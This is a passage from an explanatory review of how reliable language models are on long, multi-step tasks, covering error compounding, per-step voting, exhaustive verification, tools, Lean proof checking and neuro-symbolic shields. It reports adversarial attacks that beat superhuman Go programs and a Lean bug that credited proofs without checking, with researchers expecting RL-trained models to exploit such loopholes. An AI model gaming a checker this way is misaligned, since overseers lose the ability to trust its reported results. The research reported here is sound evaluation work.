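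A constant chance of error per move does not explain the Tower of Hanoi results either. If the first error typically comes around move 40, the error rate is roughly 2.5% per move, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Its first error came after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12, so each move must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. Random sampling of tokens was not the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always chose the most likely token.

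### Models misled by their own errors

A model's error rate can rise because its earlier mistakes cause new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt gives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

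If every step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 50%, this gives about 69 steps when p is 99% and about 693 when p is 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore makes the task a model can complete about ten times longer. The same gain would barely raise scores on a benchmark of short tasks, so Sinha and colleagues argue that slow progress on these benchmarks can hide fast progress on long tasks.

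The real models did worse than the formula predicts. When Qwen3-32B answered without written working, it was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its total correctly, even if the total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell from turn to turn.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy on turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on turn 1, so the length of the text causes some of the decline. In models with more than 200 billion weights, the effect of length almost disappeared, but the effect of earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning,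 remained. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Qwen3 reasoning models did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or because these models begin each turn without their earlier working. The second reason is probably important, because removing the earlier turns also helped models that do not write out their reasoning.

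Written working also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single reply. Without it, even models with hundreds of billions of weights could not reliably keep a running total of more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet GPT-5 made errors on sums of two numbers with fewer than 100 digits when Bie and colleagues asked it for just the answer. The tasks differ, since keeping a running total of small numbers does not require aligning long strings of digits, but the contrast suggests that the reasoning settings missing from *AI-rithmetic* matter a great deal.

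These results weaken the conclusion that Shojaee and colleagues drew from a collapse in accuracy. A model can have the plan and be able to do each step, yet still fail after many steps. But self-conditioning cannot fully explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, because it occurred in reasoning models, and Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning across turns in the reasoning models they tested. Their experiment did not measure the effect of earlier errors within one long chain of thought, which remain in the model's input.

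### Voting on every move

If each step is easy and errors are scattered, a developer can split the task into separate steps and check each one by repeating it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Tower of Hanoi. The system asks a language model for one move at a time, in a new call that contains only what the model needs for that move. It repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then makes that move. It also discards badly formatted replies, because they are more likely to contain other mistakes.

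Suppose that a single call gives the right move with probability p, and that all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong move, which is the worst case for voting. If the right move wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and any particular order of these votes has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping right and wrong gives a vote that the wrong move wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The ratio between the two is the same for every w, so

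odds of choosing the right move = (p / (1 − p))ᵏ.

If p is 99%, the odds of a correct move are 99 to 1 with a single call, about 970,000 to 1 with a lead of three votes, and about 96 million to 1 with a lead of four. A 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. The chance of getting them all right is practically zero with single calls, 34% with a lead of three, and 99% with a lead of four. A lead of four takes about a third more calls than a lead of three.

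Meyerson and colleagues completed a task of more than a million steps without an error, and they report that relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough. This shows that compounding errors do not inevitably make long processes built on language models fail. Voting on whole solutions would not have worked, since practically every attempt at a million moves would contain an error. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote on complete answers helped only slightly.

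The method depends on conditions that many tasks do not meet. Someone has to divide the task into steps beforehand, and each step has to depend on a small amount of information that the program can pass to it. The right answer must also be more likely than any single wrong one at every step. In the Tower of Hanoi, every move follows the same simple rule, so this last condition is easy to meet.

### Moves that a model keeps getting wrong

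In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where the last condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces in a row must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé put the solution strategy in the prompt and asked for one move per call. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but once n reached 12, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8% on every move.

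Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the right move has a probability of 40% and one wrong move has 60%, the right one is the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time, and the first to lead by ten only 2% of the time. Because each call sees only the current position, no later call can correct the mistake. Different models had trouble with different moves, so the difficulty depends partly on the model. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that several models voting together might do better.

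Their own remedy, called LEAD, lets the model look a little further ahead:

1. The system first asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before.
3. It throws away any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, and takes a vote on what the remaining sequences give for the current move.

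A wrong move can lead to an obvious problem a few moves later, and the model may then detect the error and revise the move. Starting one position earlier also helps because a model that has just written a correct move is more likely to get the next one right. This positive form of self-conditioning was especially strong in GPT-5.2.

With LEAD, o4-mini could solve puzzles up to n = 13 (195 moves), compared with n = 11 (143 moves) when each call handled one isolated move. This gain is modest beside a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi, which suggests that the hardest step limits a voting system more than the number of steps does. LEAD looks ahead only when the first replies disagree, so it can miss an error they all share. It takes 13 first replies when n = 13, and if a model chose the same wrong move 90% of the time, all 13 would agree on it about a quarter of the time. Pushkin and Abbé ran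 o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, so the same models might find the hard moves easier at a higher setting.

### Carrying exact numbers through 196 calls

Both voting systems rely on a program to keep track of the current position. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) instead had the model keep track, using gpt-oss-120b to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a message into a 128-bit code called a digest. MD5 updates four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds, and a single wrong bit along the way changes the digest completely, so a model cannot guess the result or get it nearly right.

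In the main experiment, exact tools did the arithmetic. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy the four numbers from each result into the next call. At one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a digest were correct (62%). If errors were independent, that would correspond to an accuracy of about 99.75% per call.

The 62% excludes 71 other runs at the same provider that produced no digest because they looped, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers aborted. The success rate across all 105 runs is 20%. The rate for proper attempts probably lies between the two figures, but Pai and Xian do not say how many of the 71 were aborted development runs. A user would regard a run without an answer as a failure, so the claim that the model succeeds on "a majority of completed runs" makes it sound more dependable than it was. At a second provider, none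 of the runs succeeded.

The model's success depended heavily on whether it could read its own earlier reasoning. When the software removed this reasoning between calls, the model usually failed within the first 24 calls. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history helps, but their task was a running total, which needs only the last value. The MD5 task also requires the model to remember which round it is in and which number goes where.

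Pai and Xian also replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and took the majority answer. They report that the pair can compute a correct digest, but give no success rate. Voting removed most of the arithmetic slips, and the remaining failures came mainly from the first copy, which put the four numbers in the wrong order or skipped calls. One such error recurred in seven long runs, all unsuccessful, in which the model jumped from round 39 to round 48. An error that recurs at the same place looks more like a hard move in Checkers Jumping than a random slip, and more votes on the arithmetic would not remove it.

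## Getting guaranteed answers from outside memory, tools and proof checkers

The best models of late 2026 usually add thousand-digit numbers correctly, but their occasional wrong answers look just like the right ones. Citing the limits of testing, some researchers argue that engineers should build ordinary programs and checkers around the network to make answers exact, rather than rely on training to remove the last errors.

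### What a perfect test score establishes

If a model gives a wrong answer with probability e, the chance that it answers all n random test questions correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 random questions without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%.

For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, so it takes about three million tests without an error to show that a model fails less than once in a million.

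The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Random digits seldom produce long runs of carries, so 300 random sums are weak evidence about 99,999,999 + 1. The bound also fails if someone picks inputs to cause errors.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat it. Even amateurs can beat this opponent, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering play into rare positions that KataGo misjudged. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of its games against the opponent. Human experts learned to beat KataGo this way too, and other superhuman programs had the same weakness.

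Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- training KataGo on examples of the positions it misjudged
- nine rounds of training in which the program and its opponent took turns to improve
- replacing the network with a transformer design

Training on the examples stopped the original opponent from winning, but newly trained opponents beat all three repaired programs. After the nine rounds, one new opponent won 81% of its games, though training it took less than 5% of the computing used for the program. The repairs helped somewhat, since finding new weaknesses took more computing than before, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

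Most of the new failures were variations on the original, which amateurs easily learn to avoid. This looks more like a missing rule than a series of separate mistakes. Strong average play had hidden the gap because KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, which Tseng and colleagues suspect kept it from exploring such positions.

Addition is much easier to test exhaustively than Go. The 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry are enough for sums of any length, while Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, too many to test a program on all of them.

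### Checking every input that a model can receive

Mohsenvand uses this property of addition in Sketchpad, the system he compared with the frontier models on long sums. The digits are on a sheet, a grid of cells that are each blank or contain one digit. A small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, does the arithmetic but never receives a whole problem. An ordinary program, the runtime, gives the model an image of three cells, writes the model's result for that step on the sheet, and then gives it the next three cells. The sheet is the model's only record of its earlier steps.

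For 478 + 256, the steps are as follows.

| Column | Carry | Top digit | Bottom digit | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | blank | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Tens | 1 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Hundreds | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Next | blank | blank | blank | stop |

The carry cell is blank or 1, and each digit cell is blank or holds a digit from 0 to 9. Addition therefore has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views, which are the 200 local cases plus 42 with at least one blank digit cell. Multiplication has 1,553 views, and subtraction and division add 651, for a total of 2,446. The same views are enough for square roots and greatest common divisors.

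Mohsenvand trained the model on all 2,446 views and then tested it on every one. It got them all right, up from 12 before this training. The full check takes three and a half minutes on a laptop.

If the model is right on every view, it is right on every sum of any length. The proof compares the model's run with a reference run in which a correct table supplies each output:

1. At the start, the two sheets are identical, because they contain only the problem.
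2. Suppose the sheets are identical after t steps. The runtime then shows the same three cells in both runs. The model is right on every view, so its output matches the table's. The runtime writes the same thing on both sheets, and they are identical after t + 1 steps.
3. The sheets therefore stay identical until the end, however many steps the problem takes.

Sketchpad also solved all 220 problems in the comparison, but that score alone would only show that its error rate on such problems is probably below 1.4%. The check of all the views also covers problems that nobody has tried.

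The proof assumes exact calculation inside the network, but real devices round numbers in slightly different ways. Mohsenvand therefore measured the correct output's lead in score over the best wrong one. The smallest lead was 3.02, so the correct output still scores highest if rounding changes every score by less than 1.51. In his tests, processing several views together changed scores by at most 1.09. Storing the weights much less precisely turned some leads of 9.4 in an earlier version into deficits of 8.9. The guarantee therefore holds only for the set-up that passed the check. On a new device, Sketchpad by default rechecks only the tenth of the views with the smallest leads, which is not enough to renew the guarantee.

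### Why the proof fails for chain of thought

In an ordinary chain of thought, a model can read all its earlier steps as it writes each new one. Mohsenvand proves that, with this access, no finite set of tests can guarantee that the model is right at every length.

His counterexample is a model that has to keep writing the same state, u. At every step, a correct lookup gives u a score of R. An extra attention head gives the wrong state, v, a score that grows with the length of the text. At step i, this score is

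4R(i + 2) / (S + 2i + 6),

where S is a constant. If S is 2,005, the score of v is 0.006R at step 1 and 0.999R at step 1,000. At step 1,002 it passes R, so the model writes v, and it never returns to u. Whatever the longest test is, some larger value of S puts the first error beyond it. If the same model sees only the current step, it never makes this error.

The theorem shows that tests alone cannot rule out such a model, but it does not show that real models contain such an attention head. Knowing more about the weights can also help. Mohsenvand proves that a model with chain of thought is exact if earlier text never changes any score by as much as half the smallest lead. Tests cannot establish this condition, so showing that a large model meets it would require analysing its weights.

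Keeping the set of inputs small also avoids having to work out how long the test strings must be, which nobody can compute for programs in general.

### Whether the network or the runtime holds the rule

The guarantee covers only the model's steps. The runtime lines up the digits, starts at the right, puts each carry above the next column and copies digits when needed. It also directs the main loop of division, although in multiplication the model chooses the next operation. Mohsenvand proved his theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the proofs assume that the runtime's procedures are correct and produce only views in the table. The runtime checks each view as it runs, and a reference version handled 1,000 random problems per procedure without producing a view outside the table. The assumption is safe because these are ordinary school methods, but part of the evidence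 for it again comes from a sample of problems.

The rule for addition is therefore divided between the network, which holds the table of local cases, and the runtime, which holds the procedure for using them. A list of 242 entries in ordinary code could replace the network and would be much faster, since the model needs about a tenth of a second per step. Sketchpad shows that a finite check can guarantee a trained network's steps on infinitely many problems. It does not show length generalisation by the network, because every view the network receives was in its training data.

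The method can in principle extend well beyond arithmetic. Mohsenvand describes work by Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), who gave a language model a fixed prompt and two symbols at a time. They checked its output on all 1,857 rules of a universal system, one that can carry out any computation given the right program.

### Calculators and code

A simpler solution is to let a language model call a calculator or write and run a short program. The tool then returns the exact result of whatever calculation it receives. Mohsenvand proves that the final answer can then be wrong for only three reasons: a tool computes the wrong function, a tool receives the wrong inputs, or the results are combined incorrectly. A reliable calculator prevents the first error but not the other two.

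Other errors still occur with exact tools, as they did in the long sums that Bie and colleagues tested and in the MD5 runs.

Training can make tool use more reliable. With four examples in its prompt, Mohsenvand's original model called Sketchpad in 81% of the test cases that needed it, and further training raised this to 99%. The share of word problems for which it set up the right calculation rose from 79% to 93%. In the remaining 7%, even an exact tool would carry out the wrong calculation. The trained model also did worse than the original on school word problems that Mohsenvand had not used before, getting 49.1% right compared with 54.9%.

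Designers can prevent some of these errors by writing a program that requires a tool call for every sum and inserts the result into the answer, so that the model doesn't have to copy any digits. Errors of interpretation are much harder to prevent. If a problem describes three boxes that hold 12 eggs each, one of them half empty, a model may send 3 × 12 to the calculator and get 36, when the correct answer is 30.

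Some answers are easier to check than to find. After solving an equation, Sketchpad puts the solutions back into it, and this check rejected all 200 wrong solutions that Mohsenvand planted. Its check on expanded expressions is weaker because, by default, it tests them only at x = 1. It would accept x² + 5x + 3 as the expansion of (x + 2)², because both equal 9 at that point, even though the correct expansion is x² + 4x + 4.

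### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean offers a much stronger check for mathematics and logic. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in the Lean language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, regardless of how the proof was found. If a model produces 99 invalid proofs and one valid one, the kernel accepts only the valid one.

The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot tell whether that statement is what people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, reaches a maximum. The paper gives three plausible translations into Lean:

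- One is correct.
- One omits the condition that the set must contain at least one point. It is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum.
- One is true but trivial. It amounts to saying that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as high, which could be the same point.

A proof of the trivial version would satisfy the kernel without establishing the theorem.

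Such faults also occur in the problem collections that researchers use to compare theorem-proving models. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined about 10,000 problems from five widely used collections and their variants. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, and a computer could confirm the fault in 398 of these, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The number of warnings is not an error rate, because the variants overlap and some warnings are false alarms.

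Many of the faults are easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by 0 gives 0. A formula can therefore look right but mean something different from the original problem. Some statements had assumptions that contradicted each other, and a model can prove anything from a contradiction.

Software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug that let one Lean command report success without a properly checked proof. It affected at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but the researchers expect models trained by reinforcement learning to find any similar loophole, because training rewards whatever the checker accepts.

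When a model translates a written proof into Lean, it can also correct errors in the argument, so a valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked GPT-6 Astra to translate it into Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the kernel confirmed the theorem without checking the written argument.

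Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. They claim only that the Lean version does not verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. This matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the paper, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true.

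They also argue that no program could guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical text in general, because it would have to resolve every ambiguity. But specialists can often check the translation of a particular theorem's statement themselves and leave the proof to the kernel, since the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

### Keeping each model call short

Another approach leaves the reasoning to a language model but divides it into short pieces. Brösamle and Eckstein had their Sudoku models periodically summarise their working. They prove that, with suitable weights, the longest piece of text only has to grow with the working memory a computation needs, not with the number of steps. A Sudoku search can take thousands of steps, but the current grid and a list of untried options fit in a short summary.

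There are still far too many short summaries to check them all. A Sudoku grid, for example, has 81 cells, each blank or filled with one of nine digits, which allows 10⁸¹ arrangements. A finite set of inputs can support a guarantee only if it is small enough to check completely or if someone can prove something about every input in it.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, instead keep long texts outside the model. The model writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. A longer text requires more calls, but each call stays about the same length.

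The researchers trained this system on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Its scores on the long tasks rose along with its training scores, whereas the same model without the outside program improved much less on the long tasks. When the solution was purely mechanical, such as following links in a graph, a model that wrote code without calling copies of itself also did well. Calling copies helped most when each piece of text required judgement, such as sorting questions by type.

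These results are good evidence that dividing a task can replace a difficult kind of generalisation with an easier one, but they do not guarantee correct answers. Zhang and colleagues count an input as familiar if the model can reasonably respond to it, which is a much looser standard than being on a list of checked cases. Errors can still compound over many calls, and voting helps only with scattered errors.

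### Networks that feed explicit rules

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a network with explicit symbolic reasoning. Typically, the network turns a messy input such as a photograph into symbols, and a program applies logical rules to them. Some systems use a shield, a program that blocks any action the rules forbid. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) explain that a shield can enforce a rule every time the system runs, whereas a penalty during training only encourages the network to follow it.

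The guarantee covers only the formal rules and assumes that the symbols mean what the designer intended. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both require the same action, the network might learn to label pedestrians as red lights, and the car would still stop correctly. But an emergency vehicle may pass red lights and must still stop for pedestrians. If it used the same network, it could hit a pedestrian without breaking its formal rules.

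A network trained only to satisfy rules can learn to ignore its input. For example, if it must label three pictures of digits so that the first two labels add up to the third, it can satisfy the rule by labelling every picture 0.

A network that reads symbols correctly may still fail to generalise. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, trained networks on visual puzzles such as Sudoku and tested them with unfamiliar digits, new arithmetic rules and longer chains of deduction. A network trained to give the solution in one step failed to generalise, while one that improved its solution over several steps, with feedback at each step, did well. Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective. Their comparison supports training on intermediate steps, but it does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the successful network also had more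 steps in which to compute.

Exact symbolic reasoning can also be slow. For some problems, the number of combinations grows exponentially with input size, so designers have to accept approximate answers or guarantees for only part of the system.

### Problems that nobody can fully specify

All these guarantees depend on a precise definition of a correct answer, and most everyday reasoning has none. No formal rule settles whether a witness is credible or which of two diagnoses fits a patient better. A partial definition can still be useful. For example, a program can ensure that a prescription stays below the maximum dose, even though it cannot check whether the drug is right for the patient.

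Bie and colleagues accept that tools can probably fix arithmetic, but their objection is broader. They see errors in addition as one example of weaknesses that nobody can fully anticipate, and they doubt that repairing such weaknesses one by one will make a general-purpose system reliable. The history of the Go repairs supports this doubt. The objection applies less to a checker that examines every output, such as Lean's kernel, which rejects an invalid step whether or not anyone foresaw that kind of mistake.

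Built-in structure also limits what a system can do. Sketchpad's algebra covers only low-degree polynomials in one variable and systems of up to three linear equations, and every new procedure needs its own layout and table. Marra and colleagues warn that wrong or overly strict rules can make a system's results worse. A model that reasons freely in words can at least attempt problems that nobody has designed a procedure for.

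Proof checking largely avoids this drawback, because the model can search for a proof by any method and the restrictions apply only to what the kernel accepts. But a person still has to state the problem formally, or check the translation if a language model does it.
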